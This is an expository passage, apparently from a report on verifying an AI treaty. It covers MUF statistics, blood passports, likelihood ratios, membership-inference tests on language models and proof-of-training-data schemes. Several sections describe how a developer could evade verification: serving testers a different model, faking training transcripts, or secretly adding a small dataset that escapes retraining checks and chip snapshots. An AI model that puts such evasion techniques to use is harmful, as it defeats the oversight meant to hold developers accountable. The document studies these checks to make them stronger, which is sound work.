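Inspectors from the IAEA have to decide what to make of missing plutonium or uranium at plants that handle it as powder or liquid. The basic quantity is material unaccounted for, or MUF. The US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* gives the IAEA's definition:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the stock measured at the end. A plant that began with 500 kg of plutonium, received 200 kg and shipped 190 kg should have 510 kg. If the operator measures 505 kg, the MUF is 5 kg. Where a site stores only sealed, countable items, the MUF should be zero, and any other value needs investigation. At a plant that processes loose material, some discrepancy is normal because no measurement is exact.

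Analysts compare the material unaccounted for (MUF) with its standard deviation, σ, which they calculate from the uncertainty of each measurement. The IAEA usually sets the false-alarm probability at 5% or less. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 5% rate puts the alarm threshold at 1.645σ. With a σ of 4 kg, the threshold is 6.6 kg, so a MUF of 5 kg raises no alarm. Planners commonly aim for a 95% chance of detecting a loss, which this threshold gives only for losses of at least 3.29σ, or about 13 kg.

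The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. The test in this example would detect a loss of that size only about 64% of the time. At a plant that processed 8,000 kg a year with an overall uncertainty of 1%, σ would be 80 kg, and a loss would have to reach about 260 kg for the test to detect it 95% of the time. This is why inspectors also use cameras, seals and more frequent checks. Stating the detection probability in advance shows that a test that finds no loss may be only weak evidence that none occurred.

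After a statistical alarm, inspectors check the records, remeasure the material and look for places where it might have collected. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the discrepancy had grown to about 70 kg of plutonium by 1994. The operator eventually cleaned and dismantled equipment and recovered most of it as dust. A panel that had treated the alarm as proof of diversion would have condemned Japan over plutonium that was mostly still in the plant. If a discrepancy remains unexplained, the agency can still report that it cannot verify the absence of diversion, and that is enough for its Board to act, as the previous section explained.

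### Blood profiles in sport

The Athlete Biological Passport records an athlete's blood measurements over time. Anti-doping authorities use it to look for the effects of doping when they have not found the drug itself. Disputes over it involve athletes and sporting bodies rather than states, but they raise a similar problem because the authorities infer a hidden act from its statistical effects.

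One of the main measures is the OFF-score, which combines haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, with the percentage of red blood cells that are new:

OFF-score = haemoglobin in grams per litre − 60 × √(percentage of new cells)

An athlete with 150 grams of haemoglobin per litre of blood and 1% new red cells scores 90. Someone who has recently stopped taking a drug that boosts red blood cells might have 165 grams per litre but only 0.25% new cells, because the body has cut its own production. That gives a score of 135.

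Software uses the athlete's earlier results to predict a personal range. It flags a single value that would occur in a clean athlete less than once in 100 times, or a sequence of values that would occur less than once in 1,000, according to the National Law Review. A personal range avoids some of the trouble the seismologists had with Nevada, since an unusual but healthy athlete is compared mainly with herself. A clean athlete still has an almost 10% chance of at least one false flag in ten independent comparisons at the 1-in-100 threshold.

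For that reason, a flag does not amount to a violation. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP) Explained* states that there is "no such thing as 'failing the ABP'". An expert first reviews the profile without knowing the athlete's name. If it looks suspicious, the World Anti-Doping Agency's *International Standard for Results Management* (2021) requires a panel of three experts to consider illness, altitude and other explanations and write a joint report. The case goes forward only if all three think doping is likely, and the athlete has a chance to offer another explanation.

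The hearing panel must then reach "comfortable satisfaction" that the athlete doped. This standard lies between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt, and rises with the seriousness of the charge. In 2011, the Court of Arbitration for Sport accepted passport evidence against two cyclists. It upheld a ban on Pietro Caucchioli and imposed one on Franco Pellizotti, whom an Italian tribunal had cleared. Hailey (2011) objected that uncertainty about the method and the lack of transparency in its use undermined the legitimacy of such findings.

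An earlier case, begun before the passport rules were fully in place, supports some of that caution. Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, was banned for two years in 2009 because of repeatedly high counts of new red blood cells, although she had never failed a drug test. Doctors later diagnosed an inherited blood disorder, and in 2015 experts appointed by Germany's Olympic confederation concluded that her counts did not prove doping. The disorder had made it misleading to compare her with typical athletes.

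### Trying the test on innocent models

In the dispute over the 10,000 reports, the complainant's experts could guard against a Nevada-style error by also running their test on models known not to have trained on the reports but known to have trained on the same published papers. Models trained on unrelated text would not be a suitable comparison. A neutral laboratory could mix the respondent's model with the comparison models and remove the labels, so that the experts had to score every model in the same way. The experts would give the panel their threshold before seeing any scores, and a team chosen by the respondent would repeat the test.

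The experts would struggle to find enough models that had not been trained on prohibited data. Seismologists had hundreds of explosions to study, and anti-doping laboratories have many thousands of blood samples. If the experts tested 20 models without such training and flagged none, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They would need to test about 300 without a false positive to show that the rate was below 1%. The complainant could train small models of its own to reach that number, but the respondent would then reasonably question whether small models behave like its large one.

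## Likelihood ratios, base rates and the prosecutor's fallacy

Suppose the neutral laboratory finds enough comparison models, and the complainant's test wrongly flags 1% of those that never trained on the reports. The test then flags the respondent's model, and the complainant's lawyer incorrectly tells the panel that the probability of a breach is therefore 99%. The 1% is the probability of a flag if the developer is innocent, but the panel needs the probability that the developer is innocent given the flag. To calculate this, the panel also needs to know how often the test catches real breaches and how likely a breach was before anyone ran the test.

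### From a test result to a probability

If 10 of 1,000 developers trained on the controlled dataset, the base rate, or prior, is 1%. A test that flags 80% of guilty developers and 1% of innocent ones will flag, on average, 8 of the 10 guilty developers and 9.9 of the 990 innocent ones. The probability that a flagged developer is guilty is 8 / (8 + 9.9), or about 45%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the imaginary developers. Let G mean that the developer trained on the dataset, I that it did not, and E the test result. The vertical bar means "given":

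P(G | E) = P(E | G) × P(G) / P(E)

P(I | E) = P(E | I) × P(I) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), which is hard to estimate:

P(G | E) / P(I | E) = [P(E | G) / P(E | I)] × [P(G) / P(I)]

The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Odds are a probability divided by the probability of the opposite, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the developer trained on the dataset than if it did not. For a flag, it equals the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 80% / 1% = 80. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/99 by 80 gives posterior odds of 0.81, which is again a probability of 45%.

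### The fallacy and its mirror image

Lawyers call the complainant's mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar 2025) illustrates it with a purse thief in a city of two million people. A witness saw that the thief had red hair and brown eyes, which 200 residents have, and the police charge one of them who lives near the scene. On the description alone, and assuming that the thief lives in the city, the probability that the defendant did it is 1 in 200, because 199 other residents fit the description equally well. A prosecutor would commit the fallacy by arguing that the defendant is almost certainly guilty because only one resident in 10,000 fits the description.

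The defence can make the opposite mistake by arguing that a description fitting 200 people is worthless. The description cut the number of suspects from two million to 200, which multiplied each remaining suspect's odds of guilt by about 10,000. Other evidence, such as the purse turning up in the defendant's flat, could then settle the case. A respondent would commit the defence fallacy if it told the panel that a test with a 1% false-positive rate proved nothing because it would flag dozens of innocent models worldwide. A positive result with a likelihood ratio of 80 would raise a prior probability of 10% to about 90%.

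A panel can still commit the prosecutor's fallacy when an expert reports a likelihood ratio. If she testifies that the result is 80 times as probable with training on the reports as without it, a panel member may conclude that the odds are 80 to 1 that the developer trained on them. As Cuellar points out, this treats the prior odds as even, which they rarely are.

The fallacy did harm in the case of Sally Clark, an English solicitor whose two baby sons died suddenly. At her murder trial in 1999, Roy Meadow, a paediatrician, put the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers at about 1 in 73 million. He had squared the figure for one death, about 1 in 8,500, which is correct only if the deaths are independent, but brothers share genes and a home. The jury could also easily mistake the figure for the chance that she was innocent. It should have been compared with the chance that a mother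 would murder two babies, which is also tiny. Hill estimated in *Multiple Sudden Infant Deaths* (2004) that double cot deaths were between 4.5 and 9 times as common as double murders. On those figures, two sudden deaths alone would make murder only 10–18% likely. The jury convicted her, and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed laboratory results.

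### How far a positive result can move the odds

Because a test can catch at most 100% of breaches, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is at most 1/α, where α is the false-positive rate. A positive result from a test with a 1% false-positive rate multiplies the odds of a breach by at most 100, and usually by less. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) urges scientists to report this ratio before they run an experiment. With a 5% false-positive rate, the ratio is 16 for a study that would detect a real effect 80% of the time, and 5 for one that would detect it 25% of the time.

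*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) counts a p-value below 0.1 as a positive result. A panel that learns only that the p-value was below 0.1 can multiply the odds that the model was trained on the data by at most 10, which would raise a prior of 1% to about 9%. Even that assumes that the true false-positive rate is 10%. The method gave no false positives on text from 20 sources that had not been used in training, but 20 clean trials are compatible with a rate of up to 14%.

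An exact p-value can be much stronger or weaker evidence than the bare verdict. Some of the p-values in Maini and colleagues' experiments were around 10⁻³⁰, and the limit of 10 does not apply to those. A p-value of exactly 0.1, on the other hand, is weaker than "below 0.1", a category that includes all the tiny values. Bayarri and colleagues give an upper limit that holds under fairly general conditions for p-values below about 0.37:

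likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

Here e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. The limit is 1.6 for a p-value of 0.1, 2.4 for 0.05, 8.1 for 0.01 and 53 for 0.001. Bayarri and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an HIV vaccine trial in Thailand that had a p-value of 0.02. On reasonable assumptions, the data multiplied the odds that the vaccine worked by only about 4 to 6, although many readers would take the p-value to mean odds of 50 to 1.

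The likelihood ratio a complainant needs depends on the prior and the standard of proof. To raise a prior of 1% to 95%, the evidence must turn odds of 1 to 99 into 19 to 1, which takes a ratio of 19 × 99 = 1,881.

| Prior | Ratio needed to reach 50% | To reach 75% | To reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,997 | 18,981 |
| 1% | 99 | 297 | 1,881 |
| 10% | 9 | 27 | 171 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 19 |

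A test whose positive verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1,881 must have a false-positive rate no higher than about 0.05%, even if it detects every breach. To demonstrate such a rate at 95% confidence, the complainant's experts would have to test about 5,600 compliant models without a false positive, but even 300 would be hard to find.

Geneticists have used prior odds to set significance thresholds. In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, which searched the genome for links to disease, assumed prior odds of 1 to 100,000 for any one link and a 50% chance of detecting a real one. It wanted odds of 10 to 1 that a reported link was real, which required a p-value threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Bayarri and colleagues report that other researchers have since replicated nearly all of its 21 findings.

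Calculating a likelihood ratio requires the test's false-positive rate. Geneticists can calculate theirs with some confidence, but *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can do so for a membership test on a commercial model. The proper method would be to retrain the model many times without the disputed text and count how often the test still flagged it. An outsider lacks the data and the training recipe, and the cost would be prohibitive anyway. Testing other unseen documents on the same model only measures how often the test flags those documents. Suppose that half of all training runs would, by chance, produce a model that scored the disputed text unusually high without having seen it, but scored all other unseen text normally. The true false-positive rate would be 50%, but a check on other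 unseen text would put it at zero.

### What the OLMo 2 figures imply

Researchers can measure both rates when they control the training, as Banaei and colleagues did with OLMo 2. Their test caught 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, so a flag on one document has a likelihood ratio of 3.8. Precision, the share of flagged documents that really are members, then depends heavily on how common members are:

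| Base rate of members | Prior odds | Posterior odds after a flag | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 to 499 | 0.0076 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3.8 | 79% |

At the lowest base rate, more than 99 of every 100 flagged documents would be non-members. The test performed far better when the researchers inserted a paper eight times instead of once. It identified 79% of members, but precision was still only 13% at a base rate of 0.2%, against 81% at 5%. The 79% is a rough figure because they had only about 100 pairs at this level of repetition. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) makes the same point about a nearly perfect test. With 100 non-members for every member and a 1% false-positive rate, precision is close to 50%, because there is about one false alarm for each real member.

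A negative result on a single document is almost no evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. The test misses 96.2% of members and passes 99% of non-members, so the likelihood ratio is 0.962 / 0.99, or about 0.97, which would lower a prior of 50% to 49%. The respondent therefore could not clear itself by pointing to a report that the test had failed to flag. A negative result from a more powerful test is stronger evidence. If a test of the whole collection would catch 80% of breaches at a 1% false-positive rate, a negative result has a ratio of 0.20 / 0.99, or about 0.2, and lowers a prior of 50% to 17%.

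### Where the prior comes from

The expert usually supplies the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury supplies the prior, a division of labour that Cuellar traces to the statistician Dennis Lindley. A statistician has no special knowledge of whether an engineer is telling the truth or how carefully a developer filters its data, and an expert who stated the probability of a breach would be deciding the case herself.

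The panel could base its prior on the dataset's history. If the only known copies had stayed on secured servers, it might choose a prior of 1%. If someone had posted a copy on a website that developers routinely collect text from, 30% might be reasonable. With a likelihood ratio of 80, these priors give posterior probabilities of about 45% and 97%, so the argument over the prior could matter more than the test. Audits of other developers would also be relevant, although a prior based only on industry figures raises the gatecrasher objection again.

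A prior of 50% assumes that half of all accusations are true before anyone has examined the evidence. That is not a neutral starting point, and it fits poorly with a rule that the complainant must prove its case. The panel also has to avoid counting evidence twice. If the complainant accused this developer because an earlier run of the same test had flagged its model, the accusation is no reason to raise the prior.

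The prior and the ratio must refer to the same population. Cuellar describes a murder case, with details altered for privacy, in which the victim's jacket lacked a zip pull and the police found a matching one in the defendant's yard. A shop had ordered five million such zips for the state. To calculate a likelihood ratio, someone had to guess how many other zip pulls were in the state. A guess of 500 million gives a ratio of 101. The prior odds that the zip pull in the yard came from the jacket are then 1 in 505 million, so the posterior odds are about 1 in 5 million. A guess of five billion would raise the ratio to 1,001 but lower the prior by almost the same factor, leaving the posterior odds about the same. A party can therefore raise its ratio by widening the population, which will mislead any panel that does not lower the prior to match.

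Negotiators could write a prior into the treaty, but they would be guessing how developers will behave years later. *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) defends leaving priors out. On this view, a prosecutor can validly compare how probable the evidence is if the accused is guilty with how probable it is if the accused is innocent, and priors help only if all parties can agree on them. Rival governments probably would not agree. But the panel cannot tell from the ratio alone whether the probability of guilt meets a threshold such as 75%, so if it ruled without stating a prior, it would still be using one. It would be better for the experts to report the ratio with a table of the probabilities it implies for a range of priors, and for the panel to explain in its ruling which row it relied on.

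### Screening many models

A treaty body might test every model routinely instead of waiting for accusations. If it checked each of 200 models against 10 controlled datasets, at a 1% false-positive rate, it would expect 20 false alarms even if nobody had broken the treaty. With only 100 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% over 2,000 tests, each test would need a threshold of 0.0025%, and would miss many more real breaches. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. To hold that share to 5% over m tests, an analyst lists the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th one with 5% × k/m, and flags everything up to the last one below its limit.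 Banaei and colleagues applied this procedure to pools of documents. The score with the ratio of 3.8 identified no members, even in pools where half the documents were members. A refined score that allowed for the noise in each document identified an average of 54 out of 4,832, along with three non-members.

Screening matters because a developer identified only that way has the industry's low prior probability of having trained on prohibited data, whereas an insider's testimony would justify a higher one. Testing other developers does not weaken the likelihood ratio against the one that the test flags.

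Running many tests on one model and reporting the best result weakens the likelihood ratio because it raises the false-positive rate. An innocent model facing 52 independent tests, each with a 1% false-positive rate, would have a 41% chance of failing at least one. Maini and colleagues use 52 scores, many of them overlapping, but avoid this problem by using one part of the documents to weight the scores and a separate part for the test. The false-positive rate also rises if the complainant's experts can choose when to stop. If they kept adding reports and recalculating the p-value until it fell below the threshold, they would eventually succeed against any developer. The panel should therefore require them to name the test, the documents and the sample size in advance.

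### Documents that share a bias

The likelihood ratios of several documents can be multiplied only if their results are independent, both for an innocent developer and for a guilty one. If each flagged report has a ratio of 3.8, multiplying gives about 14 for two reports and about 630,000 for ten. Reports that resemble one another are not independent, since their scores tend to rise together.

In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) tested image-classification models and found that similar items tend to get similar scores. Among items that were not in the training data but closely resembled one that was, the false-positive rate was up to several thousand times the rate for the whole dataset. They describe a hypothetical trial in which the accused company asks the judge to run the accuser's test on such look-alikes, and the case is dismissed because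 the test fails. They conclude that a positive result can justify further investigation but should not be treated like a DNA match.

Testing more documents does not solve this problem. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 scientific papers with posts from a question-and-answer website, and had inserted neither into the training data. The test wrongly identified the papers as part of the training data in more than 99.9% of trials, because the model had trained on other scientific papers.

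A shared bias also limits the likelihood ratio for the collection as a whole. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the disputed reports differ from the comparison documents in a way that would produce a positive result even for a model that was not trained on them. The probability of a false alarm is then at least 5%, so the likelihood ratio is at most 20. Testing 10,000 reports instead of 13, or obtaining a smaller p-value, would not raise that limit. To claim a ratio of 1,881, the complainant would have to convince the panel that the chance of such a bias was below about 1 in 1,900.

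Multiplying p-values is wrong even when the results are independent. In the Dutch trial of Lucia de Berk, a nurse accused of murdering patients, a statistician calculated the probability that she would be on duty at so many deaths and emergencies by chance. He multiplied the p-values for three hospital wards and got 1 in 342 million. By this method, a nurse with an unremarkable p-value of 0.5 on each of 20 wards would get a combined p-value of about one in a million. A court convicted de Berk in 2003. The appeal court upheld her life sentence the next year, though it said it had not relied on the calculation, and another court acquitted her in 2010.

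### How forensic scientists state the strength of evidence

A treaty panel could adopt the rules that forensic laboratories have developed for reporting likelihood ratios. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' guideline (ENFSI 2015) tells experts to report how probable their findings are under each side's account, not how probable either account is. Experts should estimate these probabilities before they examine the material, so that the results do not influence the estimates. If nobody can formulate an alternative account, the experts must say that they cannot assess the strength of the findings.

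The guideline allows experts to use a verbal scale as long as they also indicate the size of the ratio. The last column below applies the 1/α limit to each category.

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI's wording | Highest false-positive rate at which a positive verdict can reach the category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No support for either account | – |
| 2–10 | Weak support | 50% |
| 10–100 | Moderate support | 10% |
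| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong support | 1% |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong support | 0.1% |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong support | 0.01% |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong support | 0.0001% |

On this scale, a flag on one document in the OLMo 2 experiment is weak support, and so is a bare report that dataset inference gave a p-value below 0.1. Dataset inference ends in a t-test, which compares two averages. ENFSI accepts t-tests for describing findings but not for measuring their strength, so an expert following its guideline would have to convert the result into a likelihood ratio.

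ENFSI warns experts against choosing an alternative account just because it maximises the likelihood ratio. The complainant's experts would be doing this if they compared the respondent's model with models trained on no biology.

Other organizations also use or recommend similar practices. The Netherlands Forensic Institute has reported evidence this way in all its departments since 2010, according to its *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015). In the United States, SWGDAM, a working group on DNA analysis, recommends its own verbal scale and credits the idea to a 1987 proposal by the forensic scientist Ian Evett.

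Even a well-stated likelihood ratio is open to objections. Cuellar acknowledges that lay people find these ratios hard to understand, and cites an argument by Lund and Iyer (2024) that Bayesian reasoning does not justify a judge in adopting an expert's ratio as her own. Lund and Iyer think the expert should instead give the judge the information she needs to form her own ratio. Verbal labels can also mislead. A ratio of 10,000 labelled "strong support" still leaves a probability of only 9% if the prior probability was 1 in 100,000.

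Experts can be open about uncertainty in the likelihood ratio. According to the University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty*, ENFSI and the UK's forensic regulator both accept a range in place of a single number. If the complainant's test caught 80% of breaches and its false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 4%, the complainant's experts could tell the panel that the positive result was between 20 and 160 times more probable if the developer had trained on the reports than if it had trained only on the published papers.

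## Getting access to the right model

The complainant's experts can calculate a likelihood ratio only if they can run their test on the model. The result is useless if the respondent gives them a different model from the one it released.

### What each kind of access allows

Experts who can read only the model's text output, like ordinary chatbot users, cannot calculate a log-likelihood directly. They can give the model the opening of a report and see whether it continues the text word for word. A long exact match would be striking, but models rarely reproduce a text they were trained on only once, so the lack of a match means little. The experts could also estimate the probability of the real continuation by repeating the prompt many times and counting how often that continuation appears. If the probability were one in a million, they would need millions of attempts for a single passage.

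Access to token probabilities lets the experts calculate the scores that most membership tests use. But the developer may return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, which would leave gaps in a report's score. The experts would also have to send the reports to the developer's computers, so the complainant would be giving hazardous material to the developer it accuses of misusing that material.

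With the full weights, the experts can run the model on their own machines without sharing the reports. With checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, they can see whether the reports' scores jumped during a particular stretch of training. They can also search training records for the reports by name or content.

| Access | What the experts can do | Why a respondent might refuse |
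|---|---|---|
| Text output | Look for word-for-word continuations | Large numbers of outputs help a rival imitate the model |
| Token probabilities | Score each report | Probabilities make imitation easier still |
| Full weights | Score reports privately and study the model's internal workings | Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and can remove its safeguards |
| Checkpoints | Compare scores before and after a stretch of training | They reveal how the developer trains, and each may take up terabytes |
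| Training records | Search for the reports and rerun parts of the training | They contain trade secrets and personal data, and may expose the developer to copyright claims |

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) compares verification to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt. Inferring guilt from refusal is reasonable if the developer agreed to the procedure before training, but less so if a rival government demands the weights afterwards.

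### Checking that it is the same model

Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers by their questions or network addresses and answer them with a different model. The developer might also hand over the weights of a second model trained without the reports.

A cryptographic hash can rule out some substitutions. The hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different string. If the developer had deposited a hash of the weights with a neutral body at release, the experts could check that the file they received matched it. But a match shows only that the file has not changed since the deposit. The developer could have deposited the hash of one model and sold access to another.

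Without a deposited hash, the experts could send the same harmless texts to the public service and to the model they received, and compare the token probabilities. The developer would need to explain any large differences, which could have an innocent cause, such as a software update or hidden instructions that the developer adds to every conversation.

Shavit proposes recording a model's weights while it is being trained. A large model is spread over many chips, each of which holds a piece of the weights. At random moments, software on a chip would save a copy of its piece and log the copy's hash where the developer could not alter it. The software would have to be installed before training began. The developer would later have to produce the matching piece, together with records of the training that led to it. Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to check about 770 chips a year,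 from a stock of 100,000, for a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end, assuming each chip logs a snapshot roughly every ten days.

The complainant wants to keep the reports confidential, and the respondent the weights. Shavit suggests using a computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The respondent would load the weights and the complainant the reports. The cluster would then check the hashes, run the test, and output only the result. Scher and Thiergart discuss doing something similar inside a protected area of a chip that runs only code both parties have approved. This setup could also confirm that the developer uses the same weights in testing and in deployment. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

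### Proof-of-training-data, step by step

Even with the right weights, a verifier cannot see how the developer produced them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method, proof-of-training-data, for checking the developer's own account. The developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which consists of the documents in the order it used them, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints.

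The procedure begins before training, with the choice of a seed. This is a number from which a computer generates the random parts of training, including the starting weights and the order of the documents. The developer must derive it from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, and r is a random number that lets the developer train on the same data more than once. Altering one letter of one document changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the entire order of the training data. A developer therefore can't train a model first and then look for a permitted dataset that would have produced the same weights. The verifier recalculates the seed and checks that the first checkpoint contains the starting weights it produces.

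Next, the verifier tests whether each checkpoint really followed from the documents listed just before it. Models briefly overfit to recent training data, which means that they predict it unusually well for a while. Choi and colleagues measure this for a document d as

M(d) = L(d) − average L of documents left out of training

where L is the log-likelihood per token. M should rise most between two checkpoints for the documents used in between. The verifier samples some of those documents and counts how many rose by more than the median for the whole training set. If the claimed order were false, about half would. With 20 documents, 16 or more would pass by luck only 0.6% of the time. A small p-value here favours the developer, because the null hypothesis is that the claimed order is false.

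The last step is partial retraining. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the documents listed for the next segment, and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint in the transcript. Chips introduce tiny random differences, so the weights will not match exactly even if the transcript is accurate, and the verifier has to allow a small gap. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so the verifier reserves it for a few segments chosen at random and for those that look suspicious, for instance because the weights changed unusually much. The other checks use about 1% of the documents and add about 1.3% to the computation used for the original training.

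### What it caught and what it could miss

Choi and colleagues tested several ways of faking a training transcript for a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. They divided its training on 8.8 billion tokens into 18 segments. One fake transcript joined the start of one training run to the end of another, which would hide whatever data the second run had used early on. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no lasting memory of the documents listed before it. Another transcript smoothed the jump with artificial checkpoints, but these showed no overfitting to the documents they had supposedly been trained on. The overfitting check also detected transcripts that listed documents the developer had skipped, even when these made up only 5% of a segment.

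Secretly adding documents, the kind of cheating that matters in this dispute, was harder to detect. A developer can calculate the seed from the documents it declares and mix in others during training. The overfitting check missed this because the verifier did not know which extra documents to test. Partial retraining did detect it when the researchers added 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% computer code, to a single segment.

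The controlled dataset has only 50 million tokens. If the main stage of OLMo 2 1B's training were also divided into 18 segments, the whole dataset would be about 0.02% of one segment, less than a two-hundredth of the smallest addition in the GPT-2 experiment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address small additions and so cannot yet detect copyright violations. It could also miss small direct changes to the weights, or a false statement about how strongly each batch adjusted them. It does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training material during training, so nobody can fix the data or its order beforehand.

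### Later schemes

Proof-of-training-data builds on *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which proposed that developers save checkpoints to show that they had done the work of training a model. Other researchers soon found ways to fake these records. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) concluded that nobody could design a provably secure version without better understanding how deep learning works. Proof-of-training-data blocks the attacks known in 2023, but it has not been proven secure either. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer attack got past it in at least one of the paper's tests.

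Their own method compares gradients, the adjustments that training calculates from each batch of data. It first measures how much gradients vary between honest runs on different chips. None of the attacks they tried succeeded. But they designed the method for a customer who hires a company to train a model and specifies the data in advance. It does not keep the data private in a dispute, so a developer with trade secrets would have good reason to reject it.

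*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which the developer's computers keep a signed record of every training update. Each entry contains fingerprints of the batch of data and of the weights before and after the update. The system also reruns a random share of the updates. A verifier can then ask whether a particular text was in the training data. In tests on models of up to about 2 billion parameters, training with this system took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory.

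The chance of catching undeclared data depends on how many updates it affected. If the forbidden reports had affected 12 updates and the system reran 1% of all updates, the chance of rerunning at least one of the 12 would be 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. For 1,000 affected updates, it would be over 99.9%. Liu and Sharma's practical version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the program that signs the records, which runs on the developer's own machines. This assumption would be much harder to rely on if the developer were a hostile state.

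### Why a small dataset can escape every technical layer

Partial retraining is also part of Baker and colleagues' scheme, which has three technical layers and three that rely on people. Retraining helps confirm the computing that a developer declares, while sensors measure power use and similar signals to detect undeclared computing. The sensors are imprecise because AI chips can run at anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of their theoretical speed. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Even then, the scheme could miss a breach that took very little computing.

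Training on the 10,000 reports would take little computing. Training uses about six operations per parameter for each token, so a single pass over their 50 million tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, could do this in about 21 hours at 40% of its peak speed. In practice, a developer would spread the work over several chips and finish sooner. If each chip logged a snapshot every ten days on average, as in Shavit's example, there would be only about an 8% chance that any snapshot captured this extra training. An inspector would then have to choose the chip that logged it. Detection through whistleblowers or intelligence work does not depend on the amount of computing, although a small operation involves fewer people who might talk.

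### Records compared with a test of the finished model

Honest and complete records are much better evidence than any membership test. If the reports appear in the developer's own list of training documents, the panel can be nearly certain that a breach took place, because a developer has no reason to invent evidence against itself. In the OLMo 2 experiment, by contrast, a flag on one document had a likelihood ratio of only 3.8. The list would also show which reports the developer used and how often.

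Records that do not mention the reports are weaker evidence, even if they pass verification. If the checks had only an 11% chance of exposing a developer that had left the reports out, a pass would lower a 50% prior probability of guilt only to about 47%.

A membership test can show the verifier where to look in the records. If the respondent supplied its checkpoints, the experts could score the 10,000 reports on each one, although the effect of a single exposure might fade before the developer saved the next checkpoint. If the scores jumped between two checkpoints, the verifier could rerun that segment of training on the declared documents alone, including the published papers that the developer says explain its model's knowledge. If the scores rose just as much in the rerun, the developer's explanation would be sound. If they rose less, something missing from the records probably caused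 the jump.

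## Testing a single document

Once the complainant's experts have the right model, they could start by testing one report. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores for this. Most of these are based on the probability the model gives each word, and differ mainly in how they adjust for texts that are easy or hard for any model to predict.

### The main scores

Take the sentence "The freezer failed on Sunday", and treat each word as one token. Suppose the tested model makes these predictions:

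| Word | Probability | ℓ | μ | σ | (ℓ − μ) / σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 20% | −1.61 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| freezer | 1% | −4.61 | −5.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| failed | 5% | −3.00 | −3.5 | 1.25 | 0.4 |
| on | 25% | −1.39 | −1.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Sunday | 10% | −2.30 | −1.94 | 0.12 | −3.0 |

Here ℓ is the natural logarithm of the word's probability. The model also gives probabilities to all the other words that could have come next, and μ is the average ℓ to expect if the next word came at random from those predictions. The standard deviation is σ. After "on", for example, the model gave Sunday 10% and each of the other six days 15%, so

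μ = 0.10 × ln 0.10 + 6 × 0.15 × ln 0.15 = −1.94

For all the scores below, a higher number is stronger evidence that the developer trained on the text.

The loss score is the average log-likelihood per token (the mean of ℓ), which is −2.58 here. The loss itself has the opposite sign. The score is not adjusted for how difficult the text is to predict.

The zlib ratio adjusts for repetition. It divides the sum of ℓ by the text's length in bytes after compression with zlib, which shortens repetitive text more than varied text. The example sentence compresses to 36 bytes, so its score is −12.90 / 36, or −0.36.

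Min-K% averages ℓ over only the K% of tokens where it is lowest. An unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and training on the text would have raised those probabilities. Researchers often set K at 20. With K at 40, the score is the average for two of the five words, "freezer" and "failed", which is −3.8.

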